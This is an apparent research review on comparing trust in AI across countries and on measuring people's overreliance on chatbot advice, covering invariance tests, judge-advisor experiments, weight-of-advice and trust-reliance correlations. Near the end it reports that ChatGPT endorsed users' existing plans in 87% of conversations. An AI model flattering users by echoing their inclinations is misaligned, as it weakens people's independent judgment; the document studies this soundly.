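Most of this movement came from dropping six items, not from alignment. The choice of items also affected a finding about individuals. In the original study, people with populist attitudes to science rated scientists as less trustworthy, but this association disappeared when Yang and Ma used the aligned scores. The association did not differ significantly between the aligned and unaligned scores for the six remaining items.

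Alignment may have changed so little because Yang and Ma used the squared penalty, which suited their check with R² but in the "make use of" example gives the same gap as plain averaging. The standard setting might have moved countries further. A stable rank also doesn't prove that the rank is sound, since Egypt stayed first even though 6 of its 12 intercepts differed.

When countries are ranked on trust in AI, the top and bottom of the ranking are probably more stable than the middle. The choice of items can affect the ranking more than the statistical correction does, so a survey should also report how the ranking changes when each item is left out. The make-up of the sample can matter more than either. Ethiopia's aligned rank moves by 29 places depending on whether the averages use weights, and weights can't do much to correct a sample with as many graduates as the Indian one in the Melbourne/KPMG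 survey.

Trust in AI may be harder to compare across countries than trust in scientists, because what people mean by "AI" depends on which products they have seen, and those products change from year to year. Yang and Ma note that the scale for trust in scientists was developed from work with American online samples, and they recommend interviews in different countries to learn what people consider when they answer.

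### Whether a failed test matters

Some researchers think this effort is largely misplaced. Welzel (2016), in *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism*, complained that scholars reject scales because the items don't fit together the same way everywhere, even when the scores strongly predict what they should. If countries that score high on a scale of democratic values are more democratic, he sees little reason to discard the scale.

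Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023), in *Non-invariance?*, add that scales often fail because a country's average limits how much its answers can vary. On a scale from 1 to 7, a country that averages 4 can have a standard deviation of up to 3, but one that averages 6.5 can't exceed 1.66, because nearly everyone must be near the top. Answers that hardly vary can't correlate strongly, so the loadings differ between countries, although people may understand the items well.

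This warning is reasonable for questions that nearly everyone in a country answers the same way, but it explains little about trust in AI. National averages in the Melbourne/KPMG survey run from 3.2 to 5.3, and across that range the largest possible standard deviation varies only between 2.7 and 3. Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2023) also reply, in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, that models for ordered answers can handle averages near the end of a scale.

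Their more important reply is that checking scores against outside criteria already assumes that the scores are comparable. Rudnev (2016), in *Is measurement invariance just a nonsense?*, makes a related objection, that a scale can predict the right outcomes while measuring something else. Suppose that half of the variation in countries' trust scores comes from real trust and half from an unrelated habit of agreeing with survey statements. Suppose also that chatbot use is unrelated to trust but correlates at 0.6 with the habit, perhaps because both are more common in younger populations. The trust score will then correlate with chatbot use at 0.6 × √0.5, or 0.42. With 47 countries, that correlation is statistically significant and would look like strong evidence that the scale measures trust.

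A simulation in the supplement to *The Index of Emancipative Values* illustrates how such bias can contribute to correlations between countries. In *Evidence of validity does not rule out systematic bias*, Fischer, Karl and colleagues accept that factor analysis can mislead when the data violate its assumptions, but argue that a measure can show the expected correlations and still be biased.

Kusano and colleagues studied a scale of how fair people in 30 countries think their society is. The scale failed the invariance tests, but its raw averages correlated at 0.60 with indicators of good government, more strongly than the aligned scores did. They concluded that alignment had removed real differences. But 52% of the parameters differed between countries, about twice the usual limit, so alignment was poorly suited to this scale. Sterner and Goretzko (2026), in *The mismeasure of comparability*,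 then simulated data like Kusano's and found that shifted intercepts can weaken, inflate or hide a correlation, depending on whether the bias rises or falls as the construct increases. A strong correlation therefore can't show whether the raw scores were right.

Robitzsch and Lüdtke reject invariance as a requirement for a different reason. They argue that nobody can observe the "true" difference in trust between two countries, so every method has to define it by some rule, and averaging a fixed set of items is as legitimate as alignment. An item that works differently in one country may measure part of what trust means there, and removing it would then make the scale worse. They still want translations to be equivalent, and they suggest widening the margin of error to reflect how much the difference between countries varies from item to item.

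Different evidence would persuade each camp. Welzel and his co-authors judge scores by how well they explain and predict other things, the standard they defend again in *Against the Mainstream*, so a trust score that predicted nothing should worry them. Meuleman and colleagues would give weight to a score's predictions only if the intercepts were equal or a model accounted for their differences. Robitzsch and Lüdtke would ask for a reason from outside the statistics, such as a translator's report, to think that an item's unusual results have nothing to do with trust.

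The right standard depends on the claim. If the chatbot company only wants to predict where people will accept wrong answers, Welzel's standard is reasonable, provided the company tests its predictions against behaviour. It shouldn't test them against other questionnaire answers, because the same response style could affect both those answers and the trust scores. But if a newspaper reports that Malaysians trust AI more than Spaniards do, it is making a claim about trust itself. A correlation with something else can't support that claim, so Meuleman and colleagues have the better argument in this case.

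### Ranking, bands or no comparison

A survey team can decide what to publish in five steps:

1. Check that there are several items and that they measure one thing in each country. If not, publish no comparison of averages.
2. Look for response styles with balanced items or vignettes. If they could explain the gaps and the team can't correct for them, publish no comparison.
3. Test for scalar invariance. If it holds, publish a ranking with margins of error, and show countries as tied when the data can't separate them.
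4. If it fails, recalculate the scores without each item in turn, with partial invariance, with both kinds of penalty, and with and without weights. If countries stay in broad groups, such as high, middle and low, publish those bands. Mark any country that changes band as uncertain.
5. If many countries change bands, publish no comparison.

The disagreement between items helps determine how wide the bands should be. On the four-item attitude scale that Talik and colleagues tested, Americans scored higher than Poles by 0.45, 0.55, 1.31 and 0.51 points, an average gap of 0.71. If we treat the four items as a sample of the questions the researchers could have asked, the standard error of that average is the standard deviation of the gaps divided by √4, or 0.20. With so few items, the 95% interval runs from about 0.06 to 1.35, even before we allow for the limited number of respondents. Narrower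 bands would overstate the scale's precision.

For the Melbourne/KPMG survey, grouping countries into bands would probably be right if the scale passes the first two steps. Nigeria and Finland differ by 2.1 points on the seven-item average. A single faulty item would have to be off by 14.7 points to produce that gap, but answers can differ by at most 6, so even two faulty items wouldn't be enough. A response style that affected all seven items could still account for part of the gap. The countries ranked 26th to 46th have similar scores and belong in one band.

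A team that publishes no comparison between countries can still report how people in each country answered each question and which uses of AI they trust most. It can also report how their answers have changed since the last survey, as long as the wording, the sampling and what people mean by "AI" have stayed much the same.

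## How to measure overreliance in behaviour

The company with the medical chatbot wants to know how many wrong answers patients in Spain and Malaysia would accept. To find out, it has to show people answers from an AI system, including some wrong ones, and count how many of the wrong ones they accept.

### The judge-advisor experiment

The standard method comes from research on how people take advice from each other. One person, the judge, makes a decision after hearing from another, the advisor. In experiments on AI, the AI system is the advisor:

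1. The participant answers a question on her own, such as whether a rash needs a doctor.
2. She sees the AI system's answer. The researchers know the correct answer, and they have chosen the questions so that the AI is wrong on some of them.
3. She gives a final answer, which can be the same as her first.
4. After a series of such questions, the researchers pay her for each correct final answer, so accepting a wrong one costs her money.

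*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) used a conversation instead of a single piece of advice. In the first experiment, 123 students answered 30 questions about physics, logic, probability and general facts, then discussed five of them with a language model for up to five minutes each. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the correct answer every time with some students, half the time with others, and never with the rest. After each conversation, the students learned the correct answer.

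In the fifth conversation, the model always argued against the student's first answer. Students whose assistant had been right in every earlier conversation adopted its answer in 95% of cases, and students whose assistant had been wrong in every earlier conversation still did so in 61%. The model's fifth answer was correct for about half the students, so these figures measure reliance in general. To measure overreliance, we count only the cases where the model argued for a false answer. Across the three groups, students adopted its answer in 82% of those cases.

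Of the 71 studies that Eckhardt and colleagues reviewed, 36 asked participants for their own answer before showing them the advice, and 35 showed the advice straight away. Asking for a first answer lets researchers see what the advice changed, but it makes the situation less realistic, because few patients write down their own diagnosis before they consult a chatbot.

### Weight of advice

When the answers are numbers, people can accept advice in part. Suppose a man with diabetes estimates that his dinner contains 100 grams of carbohydrate. The chatbot says 160, and his final estimate is 145. The weight of advice is the fraction of the distance that he moved:

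weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate) = (145 − 100) / (160 − 100) = 0.75

A weight of 0 means that he ignored the advice, and 1 means that he adopted it completely. (The weight can fall outside this range if he moves away from the advice or overshoots it, and it doesn't exist if the advice equals his first estimate.)

The formula doesn't include the correct answer, so the weight is 0.75 whether the chatbot's advice helped or hurt. If the dinner really has 150 grams, the advice reduced his error from 50 grams to 5. If it has 90, the advice increased his error from 10 grams to 55. A researcher studying overreliance therefore has to calculate the weight separately for good and bad advice.

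An average weight can also hide how people differ. If four people average 0.75, each may have moved three quarters of the way to the advice, or three may have adopted it completely and one ignored it. With yes-or-no questions, only the second pattern is possible, so the average weight is the share of people who switched to the AI's answer.

### The four outcomes

For questions with a right answer, there are four possible outcomes:

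| | Person accepts it | Person rejects it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The AI's answer is right | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| The AI's answer is wrong | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance |

Here is an invented case in which a chatbot answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. Two groups of patients see its answers:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right answers accepted | 68 of 80 (85%) | 76 of 80 (95%) |
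| Wrong answers accepted | 12 of 20 (60%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| All answers accepted | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 |

The two groups rely on the chatbot equally often, but group 1 accepts three times as many wrong answers, so total reliance doesn't measure overreliance. The most common measure in Eckhardt and colleagues' review, used by 29 of the 71 studies, is the percentage of decisions in which the person and the AI agree. The two groups look the same on this measure unless researchers calculate it separately for cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong.

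*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) proposes separating how often people follow an AI system from how well they tell its good advice from its bad. In the invented case, patients who accepted 80 answers at random would accept about 16 wrong ones. Group 1 accepted 12, which is only slightly better than chance, while group 2 was good at spotting errors.

Overreliance shouldn't be the only number in a report, either. Group 1 ends up with 76 correct answers, the 68 right ones it accepted and the 8 wrong ones it rejected. If its members had accepted everything the chatbot told them, their overreliance would have been 100%, and they would have had 80 correct answers. (This comparison treats all mistakes as equally bad, which is not true of medicine.)

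Something similar happened in a real experiment. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people in Germany and Austria whether used cars were overpriced. A language model advised them, and its advice was right for 75% of the cars. Some people saw only the model's verdict. Others also saw what it had concluded from the photographs and from the technical details, with explanations. The figures are percentages of all decisions:

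| | Verdict only | Most detailed advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right advice accepted | 50.8 | 58.0 |
| Right advice rejected | 24.2 | 17.0 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 14.1 | 16.1 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 10.9 | 8.9 |

With the detailed advice, correct decisions rose from 61.8% to 66.9%, mostly because people accepted more of the advice, not because they judged it better. The share of wrong advice they accepted also rose, from 56% to 65%, although a change of that size could be due to chance. Both groups would have made more correct decisions by accepting all the advice, so accuracy doesn't reveal overreliance any more than total reliance does.

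### What the first answer adds

Suppose a patient wrongly thinks her rash is harmless, a chatbot agrees, and she keeps her view. Researchers disagree about whether this is overreliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and found ten that would count it, because the person ended up with the AI's wrong answer. Another ten followed a 2023 proposal by Schemmer and colleagues to exclude such cases, where the person would have made the same mistake without the AI.

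Schemmer's approach uses two rates, which *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) sets out as formulas:

- Relative AI reliance = times the person switched to the right answer / times she was first wrong and the AI was right
- Relative self-reliance = times the person kept her right answer / times she was first right and the AI was wrong

Group 1 in the invented case accepted 12 of the chatbot's 20 wrong answers. Suppose its members had already chosen the same wrong answer on 8 of these questions and kept it. On the other 12, they were right at first, then kept their answer on 8 and switched to the chatbot's wrong answer on 4. Their relative self-reliance is 8 out of 12, or 67%, so the chatbot misled them on 33% of the questions they first got right.

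The company needs both numbers. The 60% is the share of the chatbot's errors that patients end up believing, and the 33% is how often the chatbot changes a correct belief. The other 8 cases may also be harmful, because a patient who hears the chatbot repeat her mistake may stop looking for a second opinion.

The meaning of a published percentage depends on its denominator. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions together with AI systems, reports that the AI misled people in 1.7% of cases where they were initially correct. Taken literally, those cases include ones where the AI was correct too. If the AI was rarely wrong, the figure would be tiny even if people accepted a large share of its errors.

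### What changes with language models

The four outcomes are defined for an AI that gives one answer, right or wrong, which the person accepts or rejects. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) explain in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* why language models seldom fit this description.

A chatbot's reply can be partly correct. It might tell a patient the right cause of her headache and the right medicine, but the wrong dose. If she buys the medicine but follows the dose on the packet, she has accepted two correct claims and rejected a wrong one. A researcher who records only that she "followed the advice" will miss this, and so has to count claims instead of replies.

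Some questions, such as whether to leave a job, have no single right answer. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest using outcomes to judge overreliance on these questions. Under this approach, someone has overrelied if she relied on the model and didn't get what she wanted. Outcomes can be measured, but they also depend on luck. A patient can recover after bad advice or get worse after good advice, so a study that uses outcomes needs many people and a comparison group.

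In a long conversation, the patient may have no clear first answer of her own. The model's second reply can change what she asks next, and by the tenth reply she may not know which ideas were hers. Jones and colleagues had a first answer only because they asked for one before each conversation started.

When people delegate a task to an AI agent, there is also no separate moment when they accept its output. If an agent renews a prescription by itself, the patient accepts its choices by not stopping it. Some experiments with automated systems count a failure to intervene as reliance, but this measure can't distinguish a patient who checked everything and agreed from one who never looked. Ibrahim and colleagues' definition of overreliance also covers delegating a task that the person should have kept, which a researcher can't detect just by checking the agent's output for errors.

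### Reading, copying and editing

One response to these problems is to record how people work as well as what they submit. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) logged the clicks, scrolling, typing and pasting of 77 people who worked with a chatbot on three tasks. The participants ranked items by their usefulness for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarised a scientific article, and planned a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to include plausible errors and to defend them. For the article and the trip, the researchers measured overreliance as the share of planted errors that ended up in each person's work. For the ranking, they compared each person's performance with and without the chatbot.

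In the trip task, people who overrelied a lot copied and pasted five or six times a minute, usually whole paragraphs. Those who overrelied little copied and pasted one to three times a minute, and sometimes edited the pasted text. In the article and trip tasks, the patterns typical of high overreliance never included a period of careful reading at the start.

Hesitation was a bad sign, which is surprising. In the ranking task, some people paused, then typed and retyped a follow-up question to the chatbot. This pattern appeared only with high overreliance. One of these participants explained that he or she had raised objections with the chatbot, "and it convinced me." People who doubt an answer can still end up accepting it if the only source they consult is the one that gave it to them. (The pattern rests on nine people, so it needs another test.)

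These signs aren't yet good enough to identify an overreliant user. Each task had a 15-minute limit, so people may have copied because they were in a hurry. The software sorted the activity into 154 clusters, but only 18 were clearly linked to high or low overreliance. Liu and colleagues say they have too little data to build a predictive model. The trip score divides the errors in a person's plan by all 20 planted errors, so someone who asked the chatbot very little could get a good score without noticing a single error.

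### Checking in real conversations

Logs of real conversations avoid artificial tasks. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) studied 489,283 exchanges, each consisting of an AI answer and the user's next message. The conversations came from one collection that people had shared publicly and another that users had agreed to contribute. A language model classified the messages. In 368,644 exchanges, the user was responding to something that could be checked, and in 28.7% of those the user asked for support for the answer ("Are you sure?") or disputed it.

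Biswas and Lin couldn't tell how often people overrelied in the other 71.3%, because they didn't know which answers were correct, and moving on from a correct answer is appropriate. They also couldn't see whether a user had looked something up elsewhere. More checking doesn't necessarily mean that users are more careful, since people who get worse answers have more to dispute. Users also often had little to inspect. Although 31.9% of the answers referred to research, experts or some other authority, only 1.33% contained a web address.

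Conversations also varied widely around the average. Among those with at least five relevant exchanges, the most sceptical tenth had checking or disputes in over 70% of those exchanges. The classification is uncertain too. One person who reviewed a sample of the messages that the model had labelled as checking or disputing agreed with about nine in ten, but nobody measured how many it had missed.

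The biggest limitation for the chatbot company is that the analysis covers only English conversations, and one of the two collections includes only conversations from the United States. Logs from the company's own users in Spain and Malaysia would be more useful, especially if doctors marked a sample of the answers as right or wrong.

### Counting incidents

Ibrahim and colleagues also tried to count cases where overreliance had caused problems. They gave three language models the titles and descriptions of 1,339 reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and failures involving AI. All three models classified the same 147 reports (11%) as involving overreliance.

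One of the researchers then labelled 100 reports without seeing the models' labels. The human and the models agreed on 78, which is only moderate agreement once we allow for chance. Of the 37 reports in this sample that the models had flagged, the human rejected 11. Of the 63 that they hadn't flagged, the human thought 11 did involve overreliance. If the sample is representative of both kinds, the true total is about 310, more than twice the published count. (That is uncertain, because the paper says that half the sample came from flagged reports, which doesn't match the 37 in its results.)

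Even a complete count of incidents wouldn't give a rate of overreliance, because it leaves out the times people used AI without trouble. Actual counts also miss harms that nobody traces to AI, such as when a patient takes a wrong dose and never finds out why she felt ill. A country may have more reported incidents because its people overrely more, because they use AI more, or because it has more journalists who write about AI. Incident reports can show what kinds of mistakes happen, such as lawyers citing cases a chatbot invented, but they can't show whether people overrely more in Spain or in Malaysia.

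### Common design errors

Experiments remain the best way to compare overreliance across countries, because all participants can see the same wrong answers from an AI. But the results depend on choices that researchers sometimes make for convenience.

Researchers have to decide how often the AI in a study is wrong. If a chatbot is wrong 2% of the time, a participant has to answer 1,000 questions to see 20 errors, so researchers show participants far more errors than real users would see. But in some of the 29 studies with mock AI systems that Eckhardt and colleagues found, the AI always gave correct advice, so those studies couldn't measure overreliance.

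People rely less on an assistant when they notice its errors. When Jones and colleagues' assistant was wrong half the time and students learned the correct answers, its success rate in changing their minds fell from 77% to 54% over four conversations. An experiment with many visible errors may therefore underestimate how much people overrely on a chatbot that seldom fails. The difficulty of the tasks it gets wrong may matter too. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) registered the prediction that mistakes on easy tasks would reduce reliance more than mistakes on hard ones.

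Feedback also has a large effect. Jones and colleagues found that, without feedback, an assistant that was always wrong persuaded people no less often than one that was always right (48% against 38%). Patients often don't learn whether an answer was correct, so the company should probably test its chatbot without feedback.

Another error is to pay participants the same whether or not they answer correctly. Mishra and colleagues paid everyone £2.50, so participants had no financial reason to question the advice. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026), which examines payment in such experiments, notes that some studies don't describe their payment scheme. Yet in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people overrode wrong AI advice more often when money was at stake. They still said "I don't know" less often than people without AI advice, an effect that an experiment with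 only two possible answers can't detect.

Paying participants for accuracy improves an experiment but doesn't make it realistic, because a few cents matter less than a person's health. *Raising the Stakes* (2025) therefore combined payment for performance with a description of the risks. In a cross-country comparison, the payment should also be worth about the same to participants in each country.

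Without a baseline, researchers can mistake ignorance for overreliance. Suppose people in two countries give the chatbot's wrong answer 60% of the time after seeing it. In one country, 50% of people would have given that answer anyway, and in the other only 20%. The advice added 10 percentage points in the first country and 40 in the second. Researchers can measure the baseline by having a separate group answer without advice, or by having everyone answer once before seeing it. Jones and colleagues used a related correction. For the final conversation, they had picked questions that students were unsure about, so they estimated that 40% would have switched by chance. This makes the 61% for the always-wrong assistant less striking.

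A baseline can also show that a claim of overreliance is too strong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) compared people's accuracy with and without AI help on 122 difficult questions. One kind of help improved their accuracy a lot on the 46 questions that the AI got right, but not meaningfully on the 76 that it got wrong. The paper interprets this as overreliance. But if people did no worse on those 76 questions than they would have alone, the AI did not mislead them on balance, even though it failed to help them.

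The last error is to ask people whether they rely on AI and treat the answer as behaviour. Ten of the studies in Eckhardt and colleagues' review measured reliance with survey items, such as "I relied on the AI suggestion in the previous task", and one used people's intention to accept recommendations. In Jones and colleagues' first experiment, 61% of the students with the always-wrong assistant adopted its answer. When the whole group was later asked how likely they would be to follow its advice in a real situation, their rating was only 2.5 out of 7. They had learned the correct answer in between, which may explain part of the gap, but a researcher with only the questionnaire would have concluded that these students were hard to mislead.

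The same caution applies to the Melbourne/KPMG questions about using AI output at work without checking it, since those answers are self-reports too.

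## Whether a person's stated trust predicts their reliance

Suppose the company with the medical chatbot asks every new patient how much they trust AI and gives extra warnings to those with high scores. This only makes sense if people who report more trust also accept more wrong answers than other people in the same country. Most studies test the easier question of whether people who report more trust accept more answers of any kind. They usually do, but the link is weak. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, counted wrong answers separately and found that people who trusted chatbots more accepted more of the wrong ones.

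### Older automation

Patton collected correlations between how much people said they trusted an automated system and how much they depended on it, meaning that they switched it on or agreed with it. The studies date from 1992 to 2022 and cover systems such as alarms and decision aids, not chatbots.

The average correlation was .15, so differences in trust accounted for about 2% of the differences in dependence. Patton calls this a weighted average, but it matches the plain average of the 25 correlations in the dissertation's table. Weighting them by sample size gives about .16. The true average may be slightly lower, because Wiczorek and Meyer reported a significant correlation of .31 but did not report the value of a second, nonsignificant one.

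The correlations between stated trust and reliance range from −.23 to .71, but both extremes come from small samples, of 18 and six people respectively. With six people, a correlation of .71 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −.24 to .97. In samples of at least 50 people, including Chien and colleagues' three-country experiment, the range is −.22 to .45. That is still too wide for chance alone, so the link probably varies between tasks.

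These figures are about reliance, not overreliance, so they can't tell us whether trusting people are worse at spotting false alarms.

*The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) also reviewed experiments that varied the reliability of automation. Higher reliability raised both trust and dependence, but trust ratings rose twice as fast. If chatbots are similar, a company that improves its product may see a large rise in trust scores and a much smaller change in how much people rely on it. This is consistent with the low correlation between trust and dependence, because a better system can raise everyone's trust and use even if the most trusting users at any given time hardly use it more than others do.

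Trust seemed to be more closely linked to monitoring, meaning how much people look at the automation to check on it. The average correlation was −.31, so people who trusted more tended to look less. But that average comes from only two studies, with 35 people and six people. Patton excluded a third study, in which people had to click to see extra information, because clicking takes more effort than glancing. That is a fair reason, but the study found a correlation of .35 in the opposite direction, and including it weakens the average to −.14.

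### Trust in a particular piece of advice

General questions about trust may be too broad to predict a particular decision. *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* (Kopka, Majeed and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures trust in one specific piece of advice, with items such as "I feel positive about relying on the AI's advice."

They tested the items on 385 people in the United Kingdom. Each person read about a patient's symptoms and chose between emergency care, an ordinary appointment and waiting at home. They then saw advice from a language model, chose again and filled in several questionnaires. For 146 people, the AI's advice differed from their first choice, and the researchers checked which of them switched to it:

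| What people rated | Correlation with switching to the AI's advice |
| --- | --- |
| Trust in this piece of advice | .35 |
| Trust in the system (the questionnaire by Jian and colleagues) | .24 |
| General tendency to trust technology | .07 |
| Distrust of this piece of advice | −.19 |

Questionnaires predicted the decision better the more closely they matched it. With only 146 people, the gap between .35 and .24 could be chance (p ≈ .09 on a standard test), but the gap between .35 and .07 is too large for that. International survey questions about trust in AI in general resemble the scale that scored .07, so they are likely to predict reliance poorly. The Melbourne/KPMG items are probably somewhat better, since they ask about willingness to rely on AI and often name a use such as healthcare.

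Scharowski and colleagues asked whether distrust predicts reliance better than low trust does. Here distrust was the worse predictor, which partly answers their question.

Kopka and colleagues' study has two limits that matter to the chatbot company. People rated the advice after deciding whether to follow it, and someone who has just changed her mind because of a chatbot has a reason to rate its advice highly. A rating collected before the decision might predict reliance less well. The researchers also counted any switch to the AI's advice as reliance, whether or not the advice was correct, so the .35 applies to reliance in general, not to overreliance specifically.

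### What the correlations mean for individual patients

If trust and reliance both follow a bell curve, we can turn a correlation r into a more intuitive number. The chance that a person with above-median trust also has above-median reliance is

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π,

with the arcsine in radians. A correlation of zero gives 50%, the same as a coin toss.

| Correlation | Chance that an above-median truster is an above-median relier |
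| --- | --- |
| .07 | 52% |
| .15 | 55% |
| .24 | 58% |
| .35 | 61% |

(For a single yes-or-no decision, as in Kopka and colleagues' study, these figures are only approximate.)

Suppose the company has 1,000 patients and warns the 500 who trust AI most. If trust and reliance correlate at .15, the warnings miss about 226 of the 500 patients who rely on the chatbot most. If they correlate at .35, the warnings still miss about 193. Warning everyone would be simpler, but it might not work if the warnings annoy people so much that they stop reading them.

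### Predicting what people intend to do

Links are much stronger in studies of intentions. In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025) shortened the questionnaire by Jian and colleagues to three items, on whether people are confident in an AI system, find it reliable and can trust it. They call this version the Short Trust in Automation Scale (S-TIAS).

In two experiments, people imagined using an AI assistant to choose a phone plan. Some read that it had served them well in the past, and others that it had served them badly. They rated their trust in it, then how likely they would be to follow its next recommendation. People whose trust was one standard deviation higher rated themselves .75 standard deviations more likely to follow the recommendation in one experiment and .92 in the other. These figures control for the assistant's past record and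 for participants' age, education, gender and general trust.

The numbers are probably this high because the questions are so similar. "I can trust the AI assistant" and "I would follow the system's recommendation" are almost the same statement, and people answered both on seven-point scales within a few minutes. Following a bad recommendation also had no consequences, because participants didn't have to use the phone plan afterwards. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that people don't always act on their intentions, and call for tests that measure actual behaviour.

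So a trust scale reported to "predict reliance" may have been shown to predict only another answer on the same questionnaire. The S-TIAS may also predict behaviour well, but these experiments don't test that.

### Whether trusting people accept more wrong answers

Yazan and colleagues gave 199 people six difficult factual questions, such as which country has the most forest per person. Each question came with a chatbot's answer, and three of the six answers were wrong. Before choosing an answer, people could question the chatbot, search the web or consult other AI tools. A browser extension recorded the pages they opened. At the end, they rated how much they trusted chatbots for finding information.

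When the chatbot was wrong, each standard deviation of trust doubled the odds that a person would agree with it. When it was right, the odds rose by a factor of 1.7. For an otherwise typical participant, the published models imply roughly these rates:

| Trust in chatbots | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One standard deviation below average | 64% | 21% |
| Average | 75% | 35% |
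| One standard deviation above average | 84% | 53% |

(The rates are for a chatbot with a neutral tone. A warmer tone increased agreement with wrong answers about as much as one standard deviation of trust did.)

This is the clearest support so far for the company's plan, but it also shows that trust can be useful. More trusting people did better when the chatbot was right and worse when it was wrong. Since it was wrong half the time, trust had no clear effect on how many questions they got right overall. If people behaved the same way with a chatbot that was right 95% of the time, the most trusting group in the table would get about 80% of the questions right and the least trusting group about 62%. The most trusting group would still accept more of the chatbot's errors, and in medicine those few errors might outweigh the extra correct answers.

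The size of the effect is uncertain. People rated their trust after the task, so someone who had caught the chatbot in a mistake may have reported less trust because of it, which would exaggerate the link between trust and reliance. But the statistical model controls for how hard people thought each question was for the chatbot. People who trust chatbots presumably think fewer questions are too hard for a chatbot, so this control may remove part of the effect of trust.

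The finding also goes against the 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, where people who tended to trust automation detected more of its failures. Both results could be right, because a chatbot that gets a fact about forests wrong is quite different from a machine that someone has to monitor. The newer result is more relevant to a company with a chatbot.

Trusting people were also much less likely to open other websites. Checking was mostly a personal habit, with 82 people opening ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none. People checked the chatbot's wrong answers about as often as its correct ones.

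Consulting other AI tools made people more accurate, but opening ordinary websites did not, perhaps because the researchers had picked questions on which online sources conflict. Checking less may therefore not explain why trusting people accepted more errors. Checking should help more when a patient can look up a dose on the packet, and trust might then do more damage by discouraging it.

### More trust without more influence

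Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, found a large difference in trust with no detectable difference in behaviour. They asked people how they would split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another participant and some with nobody. (The sample of 572 includes about 150 people who acted as advisers and made no donation decision themselves.)

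People rated ChatGPT as far more trustworthy than the human advisers, by 0.92 standard deviations. With a difference that size, a randomly chosen person from the ChatGPT group would give a higher rating than one from the human group about 74% of the time. Yet the average donation was £25.80 after talking to ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and these differences could be due to chance.

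Trust may still affect behaviour despite this result. When advisers suggested an amount, ChatGPT and the humans both averaged about £36. ChatGPT also supported what the person was already inclined to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the human advisers. A person can completely trust an adviser that approves of their plan without changing what they do.

The experiment also cannot measure overreliance, only influence, because there is no correct amount to give to charity. It compares groups and does not test whether the more trusting people within a group were influenced more.

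In Jones and colleagues' fourth experiment, which used questions with correct answers, people followed advice from language models 83% of the time and advice from other people 65% of the time. The researchers describe this as trusting the models more, but the percentages measure behaviour. This use of "trust" is common. Raees and Papangelis note that some researchers call the adoption of AI advice "demonstrated trust", and Patton lists several studies that use dependence as a measure of trust. Researchers who define trust this way can't test whether it predicts reliance, because the two are the same by definition.

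In some cases, only one part of trust may affect reliance. Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026), in *The persuasive power of large language models*, told 403 Americans that a chatbot came from either an American or a Chinese company. Everyone actually talked to the same model, which argued against their opinion on government surveillance or social media. People who thought the chatbot was Chinese started with less trust in its good will and integrity, which the researchers call human-like trust. But they trusted its competence no less than the others did, and they changed their opinions just as much.

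This too tests whether people are influenced, not whether they accept errors. But it suggests that people's stated distrust of foreign AI companies may not predict whether they will resist a foreign chatbot's arguments.

### What makes the link stronger or weaker

People often compare a machine's ability with their own. In Patton's experiments, which used simulated tasks such as managing a warehouse, people used automation more when their trust in it was high relative to their confidence in doing the task alone. A nurse and a bus driver might both rate their trust in the medical chatbot at 5 out of 7, while the nurse rates her own ability to judge a rash at 6 and the driver rates his at 3. The driver will probably follow the chatbot more often, even though their trust scores are the same. Asking people how well they think they would do without the chatbot might therefore improve predictions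 of reliance more than adding another question about trust.

Trust plausibly also matters more when people can choose whether to use an AI system, and Hoff and Bashir proposed something similar in their review. A clerk whose employer requires her to use one will do so whatever she thinks of it, while a patient at home can close the chatbot. Patton's table doesn't support the idea. Its six correlations for people who could decide whether to use the automation average only .04 when weighted by sample size. But they come from studies with 6, 18 and 23 participants, which are too small to refute it.

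The effort of checking probably matters in a similar way. If checking takes one glance, even trusting people may do it. If it means a day's journey to a doctor, a patient who distrusts the chatbot may have to follow its advice anyway. Trust can affect behaviour most when checking is possible but a nuisance. A heavy workload might also weaken the link between trust and reliance, since busy people may accept the automation's help whether they trust it or not. Patton expected to find this, but the three usable studies had conflicting results.

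The correlation between trust and reliance also depends on how much trust varies within the sample. If the correlation is .35 in the whole population, it would be about .18 in a sample where trust varies half as much. The people Kopka and colleagues recruited online mostly trusted the advice, with average item scores between 3.55 and 3.78 out of 5, so a sample with more sceptics might have shown a stronger link.

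The advice also has to be something people could disagree about. Nearly everyone will reject a chatbot's recommendation of bleach for a cough, and nearly everyone will accept a slightly wrong dose of an obscure drug, so people with high and low trust behave the same way in both cases. Differences in trust should matter most for errors that some people would catch and others wouldn't.

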